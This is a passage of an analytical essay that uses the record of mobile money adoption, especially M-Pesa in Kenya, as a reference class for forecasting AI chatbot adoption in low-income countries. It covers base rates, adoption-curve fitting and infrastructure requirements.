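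At the end of 2020, Kenya had 33.2 million adults, 66.0 million registered accounts, 32.5 million active accounts and 264,000 active agents. The three components were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.83, so its index was 0.92. Half of Kenya's accounts were idle, yet its activity score was almost perfect, because the index uses logarithms, which shrink such differences. Adoption therefore accounts for most of the difference between countries' index scores.

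The GSMA publishes grades instead of exact scores for most countries, to protect figures that companies gave it in confidence. A grade of "high" starts at 0.60 and "very high" at 0.80. A country with 0.95 for activity and 0.80 for access would reach "high" with about 28 active accounts per 100 adults. That is a reasonable threshold for success because it means a large minority use the service, though some people have more than one account.

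The counts for 2020 and 2023 come from GSMA's *The Mobile Money Prevalence Index*, and those for 2025 from Storchi.

| Year | Countries graded | High or very high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | 26 | 27% |
| 2023 | 99 | 32 | 32% |
| 2025 | 102 | 39 | 38% |

The threshold for success matters at least as much as the year. In 2025, 59 percent of countries were at "medium" or above, but only 19 percent were at "very high", Kenya's level in 2020. Depending on the threshold, the same data could support the claim that mobile money "usually works" or that it "rarely does".

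Andersson-Manjang's list of 95 countries for 2020 also shows how unrepresentative the earlier sample was. Ten of Evans and Pirchio's 22 countries (45 percent) were graded high or very high, if Somalia's grade is used for Somaliland, compared with 16 of the other 73 (22 percent).

The difference between regions is larger. In 2020, 24 of 43 countries in sub-Saharan Africa (56 percent) were high or very high, compared with 2 of 52 (4 percent) in the rest of the world, Bangladesh and Paraguay. Some of the other 50, such as Singapore and Qatar, were rich, and people there had little use for mobile money, but the 50 also included Nepal, Bolivia, Haiti and Cambodia. "Developing countries" is therefore a poor reference class for this technology. The record gives some grounds for optimism about an African country, and much less for one in Asia or Latin America.

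These base rates mix countries that had had mobile money for almost twenty years with others that had only just started. A better measure would be the share of countries that reached the threshold within, say, ten years of their first launch. The base rates also cover only countries where a service is still running. If every provider in a country closed, it would drop off the list and the success rate would rise.

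### People, countries and launches

A forecaster could also estimate a base rate from the World Bank's Global Findex survey. Its 2025 edition is based on interviews with about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024. The forecaster could list every country where a company had launched mobile money by 2014, then count those where at least 20 percent of adults had a mobile money account ten years later. This would count people instead of accounts. However, the 2024 round left out Rwanda, which Evans and Pirchio classed as a success, and Haiti, which they classed as a failure.

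The two sources can also differ widely on a region. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 37.3 percent of adults had a mobile money account in 2024, according to the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025). That is close to the 40 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, which the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports from the same survey, and amounts to about 171 million of the region's 458 million adults. But Storchi counts only 58 million registered accounts there in 2025, about one for every eight adults, so the World Bank and the GSMA must be counting different services. The GSMA's *Mobile Money Metrics* requires a service to be open to people without bank accounts and to have more agents than formal outlets, which would rule out many popular payment apps.

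Counting launches instead of countries would give a lower base rate. Evans and Pirchio list 58 services in the eight countries that failed, including 19 in Nigeria and 15 in India. Even Kenya had seven, and M-Pesa held 71 percent of the market and Airtel Money 20 percent, leaving about 9 percent for the other five. A country counts as a success if one of its services succeeds, so an investor choosing a single company faced much worse odds than a forecaster asking about a whole country. Storchi's count of 347 live services can't be used as the total number of launches because it omits services that have closed, such as Indonesia's IMKas in 2025.

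### Whether ignition comes quickly or not at all

Evans and Pirchio concluded that ignition and explosive growth happen "quickly or not at all". If this were true of new technologies in general, forecasters could assume that a country that had not widely adopted one within about four years never would.

The medians of 17 and 63 months support them less than they seem to, because the two numbers measure different things. The first is how long the successes took to ignite, and the second is how long the failures had been running when Evans and Pirchio stopped tracking them. Any of those failures could have ignited the following month. Mexico had had only 36 months, less than Côte d'Ivoire needed, and Haiti and Nigeria had had 47.

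The data cover too little time to rule out a substantial chance of late ignition. After month 45, the seven failures other than Mexico went a combined 199 months, or about 16.6 years, without igniting. If each country had a 10 percent chance of igniting in any given year, the chance of seeing no ignitions in that time would be 0.9 to the power of 16.6, or about 17 percent. Seeing none would therefore not be surprising, even though a country with those odds has a 65 percent chance of igniting within ten years.

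Later grades provide a better test. The table covers Ghana and six of the eight failures.

| Country | Verdict in 2015 | Evidence at the time | Later GSMA grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Slow growth | 36% of adults registered, about 6% active | Very high in 2020 |
| Burkina Faso | Failed | 0.7% of adults registered | High in 2020, very high in 2025 |
| Madagascar | Failed | 13% of adults registered, 1% active | Medium in 2020 |
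| Nigeria | Failed | 7.5% of adults registered | Medium in 2020 |
| Indonesia | Failed | 14.5% of adults registered | Medium in 2020, up a grade in 2023 |
| India | Failed | About 1% of adults active with one provider | Low in 2020 |
| South Africa | Failed | 7% of adults registered | Very low in 2020 |

Burkina Faso is the clearest exception to the rule. Evans and Pirchio, who had little evidence on it, judged that it had gone six years without igniting, but it is now among the 19 countries with the highest grade. In 2025, the French phone company Orange and the lender JUMO began offering loans through mobile money, starting in Burkina Faso. Evans and Pirchio judged that Ghana ignited early but weakly, and its explosive growth came later. By the end of 2020, Ghana had 17.1 million active accounts for 19.8 million adults, and its index of 0.91 was almost equal to Kenya's. In 2024, more than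 20 percent of Ghanaian adults borrowed from their mobile money provider, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025).

Of the other failures, Haiti was at "medium" in 2020 and Mexico at "low", so Burkina Faso was the only one of the eight to have reached "high". The GSMA has since revised its 2020 figures and now puts 13 countries at "medium" instead of 18, so some of the "medium" grades may be too high, and Nigeria's looks like one of them. In a 2023 research review, Jack, Suri and eight co-authors report that only 9 percent of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account in 2021, compared with 67 percent in Kenya, and they call Nigeria's service both poorly deployed and poorly adopted.

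The early verdicts therefore predicted the later grades quite well. All seven of the rapid growers that the GSMA grades separately were high or very high in 2020, compared with one of the eight failures. One in eight is a rough estimate from a tiny sample, but it suggests that a country that has missed the first wave could catch up within the next five or six years but probably won't.

The distribution of countries also counts against an all-or-nothing pattern. If mobile money either took off or failed in each country, most countries should be near the top or bottom of the index. In 2025 there were 19 at "very high", 20 at "high", 21 at "medium", 27 at "low" and 15 at "very low". Many countries are therefore in between, though some of them may be on their way up.

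Late growth sometimes follows a new launch. Ethiopia already had mobile money in 2020, when the GSMA graded it "low". The state phone company, Ethio Telecom, launched TeleBirr in 2021, Safaricom brought M-Pesa to the country in 2023, and the GSMA raised Ethiopia's grade to "medium" that year. Adoption looks very slow if we count from the country's first launch, but fairly quick if we count from 2021.

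### M-Pesa in South Africa and India

Even a reference class of only M-Pesa launches has a mixed record. Vodafone, the British phone group that developed M-Pesa, and its affiliates also launched it in several countries outside Kenya. It did well in Tanzania. In South Africa, Vodafone's subsidiary Vodacom launched it with Nedbank, a local bank, in 2010, relaunched it in 2014 and closed it in 2016. In India, Vodafone launched it in 2013, and the merged company Vodafone Idea decided to close it in 2019.

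South Africans needed M-Pesa less than Kenyans did. In 2011, 54 percent of adults in South Africa had an account at a bank or similar institution, compared with 42 percent in Kenya, and South Africa had nearly twice as many bank branches per adult. Heyer and Mas had warned that customers with good alternatives would be hard to win over. South Africa was also far richer than Kenya, with higher phone ownership and better roads and banks, so a forecaster who treated infrastructure as an advantage in every case would have expected M-Pesa to do better there.

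Lack of demand is a weaker explanation for India. Heyer and Mas found that sending money through the Indian post office cost 5 to 15 percent of the sum and typically took five to seven days, so a service like M-Pesa should have had plenty of customers. But Indian rules gave banks the leading role, and M-Pesa was one of many competing services. Vast numbers of Indians now pay by phone using UPI, a national system launched in 2016 for sending money between bank accounts. UPI is not mobile money by the GSMA's definition, because it works through ordinary bank accounts. A forecaster in 2013 would have been right to predict that Indians would take to paying by phone, but wrong to predict that they would take to M-Pesa. Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI if they name a product when they mean an activity.

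### Whether a chatbot has to ignite

Mobile money is a payment network, so it is useless to someone who has nobody to pay, whereas a chatbot can answer a farmer's question about her maize even if no one else in the district has heard of it. This difference affects which parts of mobile money's history a forecaster can use to predict AI adoption.

Suppose a market trader regularly pays 20 people, saves 10 cents a month for each of them who uses mobile money, and values the time and trouble of keeping up her own account at $1 a month. She gains only if more than ten of them use it. If eight do, she gives up her account and the service gets slightly worse for those eight, but if twelve do, she stays and it gets slightly better for them. Small differences early on can therefore decide whether a network grows or collapses.

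Now suppose a chatbot costs her $1 a month in data and is worth $2 to her. She will use it whether or not her contacts do, and a neighbour who values it at 50 cents will not use it even if everyone else in the market does. The number of users rises as data gets cheaper or the answers get better, with no tipping point.

The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. M-Pesa customers could send money to people who hadn't registered, although they needed agents at both ends. There is also surprisingly little research on how strong the network effects in mobile money are, as Jack, Suri and their co-authors note. The exception they cite is an experiment in Mozambique by Batista and Vicente, who gave new accounts to 200 farmers. They also gave accounts to some of these farmers' two closest farming friends, which increased use by both the farmers and their friends.

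Other users still affect how a chatbot spreads. Heyer and Mas noticed that word of mouth reduced M-Pesa's marketing costs, and that experienced customers helped newcomers. Both could happen with AI. More users in a language might also lead companies to improve their models in that language. These effects make a useful product spread faster, but they don't determine whether it is useful at all.

General chatbots should therefore be less prone to a common failure in mobile money, where a service people wanted collapsed because too few of them joined at once. They also lack the feedback that helped M-Pesa grow so quickly once it had critical mass. Anyone who expects AI adoption to follow Kenya's curve needs another reason for the steep part, such as a sudden fall in price or a good chatbot being added to an app people already use. The sensible default is slower and steadier growth, with fewer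 countries near zero and fewer sudden takeoffs. Microsoft's worldwide figures fit this so far, rising by 1.0 to 1.5 points from one period to the next, though a worldwide average could easily hide a takeoff in a small country.

Low AI use today is therefore also weak evidence of low use later. Mobile money took off after a slow start in Burkina Faso and Ghana, and there is less reason to expect AI to need early ignition, because a person can benefit from it even if nobody else uses it. ChatGPT has been public for four years, about as long as the slowest of Evans and Pirchio's successes took to ignite, but countries with little AI use would be running out of time only if AI had to ignite early.

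Some AI services need several groups of people at once. A service that matches farmers with buyers is useless to farmers if no buyers use it, and one that reaches villagers through paid local advisers needs enough customers to keep the advisers interested. Companies launch such services country by country, much as they launched mobile money, and many will probably close. The closest past cases for forecasting one of these services are the individual mobile money launches, including the 19 in Nigeria.

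## Measuring how fast mobile money spread

We can estimate the odds that a service catches on by counting launches, but to forecast when, we also need to know how fast adoption spreads. Kenya is the best place to measure that speed, because Jack and Suri surveyed the same households several times between 2008 and 2014.

### The Kenyan curve

Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, follow 2,282 of the 3,000 households covered by a round of interviews that began in September 2008, 18 months after M-Pesa's launch. The share with at least one member who used M-Pesa rose from 43.3 percent in that round to 69.8 percent at the next interview. For most of these households, the next interview took place in a round that began in December 2009, 15 months after the first. The interviewers missed 265 of them in that round and reached them in one that began in June 2010.

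Later rounds supply the rest of the curve. Jack and Suri's *M-PESA extends its reach* reports the 2011 figure, and Suri's 2017 review of the research reports the 2014 figure.

| Date | Households with an M-Pesa user or account | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | 0% | Launch |
| September 2008 | 43% | Panel of 2,282 |
| December 2009 | 70% | Same panel |
| 2011 | 86% | Outside Nairobi |
| 2014 | 97% | Surviving sample |

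These figures are probably a little high for Kenya as a whole. The researchers left out the sparsely populated north and north-east, where 8 percent of Kenyans lived, and sampled only places that already had an agent. They also lost touch with about 24 percent of the original households before the second interview. A household counted as a user if any member had ever used M-Pesa for any purpose, but of about 1,000 users whom Jack and Suri interviewed individually in 2010, 74 percent used it at least once a month.

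Household adoption was almost complete by 2014, but M-Pesa kept growing. Safaricom (2022) reported 30 million monthly active customers in Kenya, and TechAfrica News (2026) reported 40 million four years later. A forecaster who counted households would have considered the market full at least eight years before that increase began.

### Who adopted first

Better-off, better-educated and urban Kenyans adopted first. Jack and Suri give the share of households using M-Pesa in each group in the first two rounds.

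| Households | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter, by spending | 19% | 40% |
| Second quarter | 37% | 64% |
| Third quarter | 53% | 79% |
| Richest quarter | 65% | 93% |
| Without a bank account | 25% | 50% |
| With a bank account | 62% | 86% |
| Rural | 29% | 59% |
| Urban | 53% | 76% |

In 2008, households with a bank account were two and a half times as likely to use M-Pesa as those without one, which doesn't fit Jack and Suri's summary that people with and without accounts took it up in roughly equal proportions. Earlier adopters also had more schooling. The heads of households that adopted by 2008 had 10.2 years of education on average, against 7.9 years for those that adopted by 2009 and 4.9 for those that had still not adopted. Men were ahead of women, though the gap was closing in relative terms. Jack and Suri report in *The adoption and impact of M-PESA* that use rose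 from 25 to 54 percent among men and from 15 to 41 percent among women.

M-Pesa reached poorer people quickly. Between the two rounds, the gap in use between the richest and poorest quarters grew from 46 percentage points to 53, but the richest quarter went from 3.4 times as likely as the poorest to use M-Pesa to 2.3 times as likely. By 2011, nearly all of the richest quarter had adopted it, and the percentage-point gap was shrinking too. Outside Nairobi, nearly three-quarters of the poorest quarter, who lived on $1.10 or less per person per day, were using M-Pesa by then.

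The gap between richer and poorer people can widen in percentage points even if poorer people catch up soon afterwards. In Kenya, the falling ratio between the two groups' use was a better early sign of catching up. For AI use, the ratio between the Global North and Global South, as Microsoft defines them, has barely moved.

Rich users also made it easier for poor ones to join. Safaricom charged the same fees in remote Turkana as in Nairobi, and Jack and Suri think business from richer customers helped to sustain the service for everyone else. The number of agents roughly quadrupled between the first two survey rounds, which brought the service closer to rural customers.

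### Comparing M-Pesa with older technologies

*Documenting the Birth of a Financial Economy* (Suri, Jack and Stoker, 2012) reports that Kenyans took up mobile money faster than Americans had taken up most modern technologies with documented histories. In 2010, Suri told MIT News that she didn't think anybody had expected it to take off so fast.

The comparison describes those few years fairly, but it leaves out what people needed before they could start. An American family that wanted a refrigerator had to buy an expensive machine and have electricity at home. A Kenyan with a Safaricom SIM card could register for M-Pesa in minutes, and 69 percent of households in the panel already owned a mobile phone in the first round. Kenya's first mobile phone companies had started in the mid-1990s. Measured from then, the move from no mobile phones to 70 percent of households using mobile money took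 about 14 years, which is still fast but less remarkable.

An invention's date also matters. In the United States, most technologies that appeared before about 1950 spread slowly, with radio as the exception, while later ones generally spread faster. A service launched in 2007 should therefore look fast next to a list that includes much older inventions, even if there is nothing special about it. Jack and Suri made a similar point about mobile phones, which spread more than five times as fast as landlines. Landlines took 100 years to reach 80 percent of people, but such speeds are hard to compare directly because each new technology builds on earlier ones.

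The comparison also sets mobile money's fastest country, not a typical one, against a range of American technologies.

### Fitting a logistic curve to two surveys

The use of a new technology tends to follow a stretched S. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the people most likely to want it run out. The logistic curve is the simplest common formula with this shape:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

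Here s(t) is the share of households using the technology at time t, measured in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint, t0, is when use reaches half the ceiling, r is the growth rate per year, and exp is the exponential function. While few households use the technology, the number that do multiplies by about exp(r) each year.

Rearranging the formula gives r(t − t0) = ln(s / (K − s)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate times the interval between two surveys therefore equals the change in ln(s / (K − s)) between them.

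Suppose a forecaster in early 2010 had only the first two rounds, rounded to 43 and 70 percent. With a ceiling of 97 percent, which is where Kenyan households ended up, the calculation is:

r × interval = ln(0.70 / 0.27) − ln(0.43 / 0.54) = 0.95 + 0.23 = 1.18

With a ceiling of 75 percent, it is:

r × interval = ln(0.70 / 0.05) − ln(0.43 / 0.32) = 2.64 − 0.30 = 2.34

A careful forecaster might well have chosen the lower ceiling by taking phone ownership as the limit, since 76 percent of households owned a mobile phone in the second round. Dividing by the interval of 1.25 years gives the growth rates, and the other rows follow from the formula.

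| | Ceiling of 97% | Ceiling of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r, per year | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Early growth in users, per year | 2.6-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Midpoint t0 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Share implied at launch in March 2007 | 16% | 6% |
| Share forecast for mid-2011 | 89% | 75% |

Both curves fit both surveys exactly, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 70 percent. The formula has three unknowns, so two surveys can't determine the ceiling or the speed, and a forecaster who guesses the ceiling wrong will get the speed wrong too. Other sources of error are small by comparison. For example, allowing for the 265 late interviews lengthens the average interval to 15.7 months and lowers the first growth rate only from 0.94 to 0.90.

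Checking the curves against the launch would not have helped either. Nobody could use M-Pesa before it launched in March 2007, so the true share at launch was about zero. The curve with the lower ceiling came closer, with 6 percent compared with 16 percent for the other curve, but its forecast was the one that failed. It forecast 75 percent for households outside Nairobi, and 86 percent of them used M-Pesa by 2011.

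### Adding the launch date with the Bass model

A logistic curve never starts from exactly zero, which makes it awkward for a product with a known launch date. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that does start there. It assumes that people adopt for two reasons: something outside the group of users persuades them, such as an advertisement, or existing users do. If F(t) is the share of all eventual users who have adopted t years after launch, then:

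dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is the speed at which F grows. On the right, 1 − F is the share of eventual users who have yet to adopt. The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which they adopt without any influence from other users, and q measures the added pull of those users, which grows as F grows. If p is zero, the equation describes a logistic curve. Starting from F(0) = 0, the solution is:

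F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

The share of all households using the technology is then s(t) = K × F(t), with K as the ceiling again.

The launch now counts as a third point, but fitting the model to Kenya still doesn't determine the ceiling. With a ceiling of 97 percent, p is about 0.29 and q about 0.44. With 75 percent, p is about 0.17 and q about 1.66. Both versions start at zero and reach 43 percent after 18 months and 70 percent after 33, but they imply different reasons for the growth. The pull of existing users, q, is about one and a half times as large as p in the first version and almost ten times as large in the second. Whether Kenyans appear to have adopted M-Pesa mainly because their friends had done so therefore depends on the assumed ceiling.

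Safaricom's own records would have misled the forecaster again. M-Pesa had 2.07 million registered customers on its first birthday. Kenya had 40 million people and between four and five to a household, which makes roughly 9 million households, so no more than about 23 percent of them could have had a registered customer. The version with the lower ceiling gives 24 percent for that date and the one with the higher ceiling gives 29 percent, so the lower ceiling, which was wrong, would again have fit better.

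*Macroscopic and microscopic perspectives for adoption of technologies in the USA* (Carvalho, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2020) presents a more elaborate model, which simulates people who respond to advertising and social contact, including contrarians who do the opposite of the majority. Such a model may describe a completed adoption curve better, but it has more unknowns, so it would be even harder to estimate from two or three early surveys.

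One more survey could have distinguished the two versions of the Bass model, which predict 83 and 74 percent for December 2010. Until such data exist, it makes sense to run the forecast with several ceilings and to look for evidence about the ceiling outside the curve, such as who could use the technology and who would want to. This is even more important for AI use in the Global South as Microsoft defines it, which at 16.2 percent is still too low for its curve to show where it will level off.

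### Slower countries and the world total

In Tanzania, another early starter, 32 percent of people over 15 had a mobile money account in 2014, according to Suri. The share was 35 percent in Uganda and only 2.3 percent in Nigeria. These figures are not comparable with Kenya's 97 percent, which counts households. A little under half of Kenyan adults in the survey used M-Pesa at the end of 2009, so Kenya had gone further in under three years than Tanzania had by 2014. That difference is large, but much smaller than the gap between 97 and 32 percent.

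The share of adults with a mobile money account across all developing economies rose from 4 percent in 2014 to 10 percent in 2021, according to the 2023 review by Jack and Suri and their co-authors. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of about 0.14 a year, and the assumed ceiling hardly affects this rate because both shares are so low. The same calculation for Kenyan adults, who went from about 20 to 47 percent in 15 months, gives a rate of about 1.0 a year with a ceiling of 97 percent. By this measure, Kenyan adults adopted mobile money roughly seven times as fast as adults across developing economies.

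Annual percentage growth in the worldwide value of transactions has also slowed since the early years. GSMA's *Mobile Money accounted for $2 trillion in transactions in 2025* (2026) describes the growth as exponential and reports that the industry took 20 years to reach $1 trillion a year and only four more to double that. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year. If the total had always grown at that rate, it would have been about $31 billion in 2001. Mobile money then consisted of little more than one new service in the Philippines, so growth must have been much faster in the early years.

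Active accounts have grown at a similar pace, about 21 percent a year. Customers used 134 million accounts in the last 90 days of 2015 and 894 million in the same period ten years later. The world total combines countries where growth began at different times, from the Philippines in 2001 to Ethiopia, where use surged after 2021, so it rises more gradually than use did in any country where the service caught on quickly. This kind of total is a better comparison for forecasts of AI use across a whole region, while Kenya's speed is more relevant to questions about a single country.

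### How well people forecast mobile money

M-Pesa grew faster than the people closest to it expected. Business Daily's *Michael Joseph looks back at M-Pesa growth seven years later* (2014) recounts that Joseph, then Safaricom's chief executive, planned to sign up 350,000 customers in the first year. He then told his team, "without too much thought", to go for one million in nine months. The team beat both targets, which he had privately considered impossible.

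Jack and Suri didn't expect mobile money to spread so fast either. When they designed their first survey, they feared they would find too few users for meaningful statistics, so they oversampled places with many agents. Hughes and Lonie, who ran the project for Vodafone, were instead too optimistic about the work before the launch. They recall in *M-PESA* (2007) that a pilot they had expected to take several months took almost two years, an example of the planning fallacy.

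Once Kenya had succeeded, forecasters expected too much of other countries. The best-known estimate came from a study of 147 countries by the GSMA, McKinsey and CGAP, a research centre that promotes financial services for the poor. It estimated that about 360 million people without bank accounts might use mobile money by 2012, up from 45 million in 2009. The table compares this estimate, Safaricom's targets and the forecast by Edgar, Dunn & Co with what happened. The worldwide outcomes, taken from Suri, are for the end of 2015, which gives the forecasters three or four extra years.

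| Forecast or target | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Safaricom's plan: 350,000 customers in a year | 2.07 million | Too low by a factor of 5.9 |
| Joseph's target: 1 million customers in nine months | 1.3 million | Too low by a factor of 1.3 |
| Edgar, Dunn & Co: 615 million wallets in use by 2011 | 411 million registered accounts in 2015 | Too high by a factor of at least 1.5 |
| CGAP, GSMA and McKinsey: about 360 million users without bank accounts by 2012 | 134 million active accounts in 2015, including those of people with bank accounts | Too high by a factor of at least 2.7 |

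The estimate of 360 million was too high. McKinsey's *Capturing the promise of mobile banking in emerging markets* based it on phone companies everywhere matching the adoption rates of "some early movers". The study projected that 1.7 billion people would have a phone but no bank account by 2012, so 360 million would be 21 percent of them. Take-up of existing services ranged from 1 to 35 percent, and regional rates ranged from around 5 percent in Asia to 22 percent in Eastern Europe. The estimate in effect applied the best region's rate to the whole developing world. Asia's rate would have given 85 million, which was much closer to the actual number.

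People also tended to drop the condition when they repeated the number. CGAP wrote that as many as 364 million low-income people "will use mobile money three years from now". Harvard Kennedy School (2009) said phone companies stood to earn $7.8 billion from serving 364 million clients. The GSMA had its own reason to prefer a large number. GSMA's *Quarterly Update* (2009) presented the study under a headline about a $5 billion opportunity and said that operators needed a clear view of the market to decide what to invest. A company's launch target can be biased low, since managers may prefer one they can beat, so neither kind of number is a pure measure of forecasting skill.

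The companies that launched services were optimistic as well. In a later CGAP survey, 43 percent of respondents believed their services would take less than three years to bring in more cash than they cost. M-Pesa, the most successful service, reached that point only in its third year. Respondents also expected mobile money to provide 10 percent of a phone company's revenue within ten years of launch. Safaricom got 11 percent of its revenue from M-Pesa in 2010, so on this measure most companies allowed far more time than Safaricom had needed.

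One forecast from the same years was accurate. Around 2010, Safaricom's chief executive and other observers expected the company's share of Kenya's phone market to fall from nearly 80 percent to about 65 percent within three or four years. Safaricom reports that its share was 65.1 percent in 2013 and 67.8 percent in 2014. Market share was easier to forecast than the number of M-Pesa users because Safaricom had been selling phone service since 1997 and new competitors were clearly cutting into its market. The forecasters of 2009 had evidence from only a handful of young mobile money services.

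## Checking the infrastructure that each technology needs

Early adoption figures can't show where use of a new service will level off, but a forecaster can estimate the limit by counting the people who already have what the service requires. In M-Pesa's early years, an estimate based on phone ownership would have been too low, because Kenyans kept buying phones. A missing requirement limits adoption much less when people are already acquiring it for other reasons.

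### What M-Pesa needed and what AI needs

An M-Pesa customer needed a basic phone, a 2G signal (enough for calls and text messages), somewhere to charge the phone now and then, and the ability to follow a short menu and type numbers. Kenyans had already acquired most of this to make calls, and the same towers carried both calls and M-Pesa's messages. M-Pesa's costly addition was its network of agents. Deena Mousa (2026) notes in *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* that landlines reached under 2 percent of adults in much of sub-Saharan Africa, whereas mobile networks reached about half within two decades. Mobile users didn't have to wait for electricity at home, because a basic phone runs for days on one charge and its owner can charge it at a shop.

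With AI, the requirements depend on how people reach the model.

| Service | Device | Connection | Charging | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Pesa | Any mobile phone | 2G | Occasional | A short menu |
| AI app or website | Smartphone or computer | Mobile broadband or better | Frequent | Yes |
| AI in a messaging service such as WhatsApp | Usually a smartphone | Slow data connection | Frequent | Yes |
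| AI by text message | Any mobile phone | 2G | Occasional | Yes |
| AI by voice call | Any mobile phone | 2G | Occasional | No |
| Small AI model on the device | Smartphone or laptop with enough memory | None once installed | Frequent | Varies |

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes three AI services of less familiar kinds. PROMPTS answers Kenyan mothers' questions in Swahili by text message. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call. Nuru diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, using a phone that can be offline. Text and voice services need roughly the same infrastructure as M-Pesa did, and callers don't have to be able to read, so mobile money is a closer precedent for these services than for the apps and websites that dominate AI adoption figures. Rawat, He and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Billion AI Index*, find the same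 adaptations across health, farming and education projects in poor places: offline use, low-bandwidth screens, voice, text messages and support for cheap phones.

Even a phone call doesn't reach everyone directly, because only 63 percent of adults in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind, according to the World Bank. A typical smartphone there costs about 60 percent of a month's income, compared with about 4 percent in high-income countries. For the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa, Mousa puts the cheapest device that can go online at about 99 percent of a month's income. Governments can make phones more affordable. The World Bank reports that handset purchases in Kenya more than tripled after the government removed a 16 percent tax on them, although sales were growing quickly anyway and removing the tax can't account for all of the increase.

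An AI model that runs on the phone itself works without a connection but requires a better phone. The World Bank estimates that a model with up to 10 billion parameters needs between 2 and 20 gigabytes of memory. People with the worst signal often have the cheapest phones, so many of them may first encounter such a model on a nurse's or farm adviser's phone. Keeping a smartphone charged is also harder, because its battery runs down much faster than a basic phone's and fewer than half the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023.

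*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within reach of mobile broadband but only 37 percent use the internet, so most of those who are offline could get a signal. The paper cites a 2022 survey of five African countries in which 77 percent of internet users said something limited their use, and two-thirds of those people named the cost of data. Some phone companies sell cheaper plans for social media, or include a text-only version of Facebook and WhatsApp free with a bundle. A chatbot inside WhatsApp may therefore cost nothing extra to use on a plan where the same chatbot in its own app would use up paid data.

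Someone still has to pay for the computing that AI uses. M-Pesa charged for transfers from the start, so Safaricom earned more as more people used it. A free chatbot costs its owner a little with every answer, and the World Bank warns that a company may offer free access to gather data and customers, then charge for it later. Forecasts of AI use among poor people usually rest on the unstated assumption that the price will stay at or near zero.

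### Connection and use among the connected

A simple identity separates people who can't get online from people who are online but don't use AI:

AI user share = connected share × use among the connected

The connected share is the proportion of people who use the internet. If 40 percent of a country's people are online and a quarter of them use AI, the AI user share is 10 percent.

Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet use among the 111 for which Microsoft makes separate estimates. On average, 9 percent of working-age people there used AI, compared with 23 percent of those who were online. Dividing 9 by 23 gives an online share of about 39 percent. In the other economies, an average of 20 percent of people who were online used AI. They concluded that the main barrier in the 15 is access, and that people there who are online want AI as much as people elsewhere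 do.

The 39 percent is only approximate, because it is a ratio of two averages. Pakistan and Guatemala show why:

| | AI user share | Use among the connected | Connected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 9.65% | 33.45% | 28.8% |
| Guatemala | 13.69% | 23.81% | 57.5% |
| Average | 11.67% | 28.63% | 43.2% |

Within each country, dividing the AI user share by the rate of AI use among connected people gives the connected share. Dividing the averages gives 40.8 percent instead of 43.2 because it gives more weight to countries where connected people use AI heavily, here Pakistan. Rounding adds to the error, since 9 could be anything from 8.5 to 9.5 and 23 anything from 22.5 to 23.5, which puts the result between 36 and 42 percent. The averages also count every economy equally, whatever its population.

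A more serious problem is that nobody measured AI use among connected people. Microsoft estimated the share of people who use AI and divided it by the share who are online, which magnifies any error in the estimate. Microsoft gives Burundi, for example, the pooled East African average of 6.37 percent. Dividing that by the small share of Burundians who are online implies that 55 percent of connected Burundians use AI, a higher rate than in Norway. Misra and colleagues sensibly kept Burundi out of the 15, but the figures for the remaining countries rely on the same method. The two shares also cover different people, since the AI figure is for ages 15 to 64 and the internet figure is for everyone. If 39 percent of a young country's population is online but 50 percent of its working-age people are, then a 9 percent user share means that 18 percent of connected working-age people use AI, not the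 23 percent that this method gives.

The World Bank's estimates for people who are online are very different. It estimates that by April 2025 nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries had. Between them were the upper-middle-income group, at 5.8 percent, and the lower-middle-income group, at 4.7 percent. Use falls steeply with income in these estimates but hardly at all in the other source, and the World Bank's focus on one product can't easily explain the difference. In a country where 39 percent of people are online, the lower-middle-income rate would mean that about 1.8 percent of the population uses ChatGPT. Until a survey settles the matter, the claim that access is the main barrier is a reasonable guess for some of these countries, not an established finding.

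The identity is still useful for forecasting if the forecaster doesn't assume that new internet users will use AI as much as existing ones. Suppose the connected share in the 15 economies rises from 39 to 60 percent. If the newcomers use AI at the present rate of 23 percent, the user share reaches 13.8 percent. If they use AI at half that rate, the user share reaches only 11.4 percent. The lower figure seems more likely at first, since people who come online late tend to be poorer and less educated, as late adopters of M-Pesa were. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers may differ in their skills and the quality of their connections.

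Text and voice services need an extra term, because their users may never go online:

AI user share = (connected share × use among the connected) + (unconnected share × use among the unconnected)

If one in ten of the 61 percent who are offline began calling a voice service, that would add 6.1 percentage points, more than either of the increases above. AI would most resemble M-Pesa in this second term, which Microsoft's data can't capture.

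### Teachers in Sierra Leone

Björkegren and colleagues studied people in Sierra Leone who have a phone and a weak connection but little else. The country's GDP per head was about $509 in 2021. In 2020, 34 percent of its secondary schools had electricity and 8 percent had internet access. Among primary schools, 6 percent had electricity and 1 percent had internet access. But 86 percent of schools were within range of a mobile signal, and 91 percent of the teachers surveyed used WhatsApp every day.

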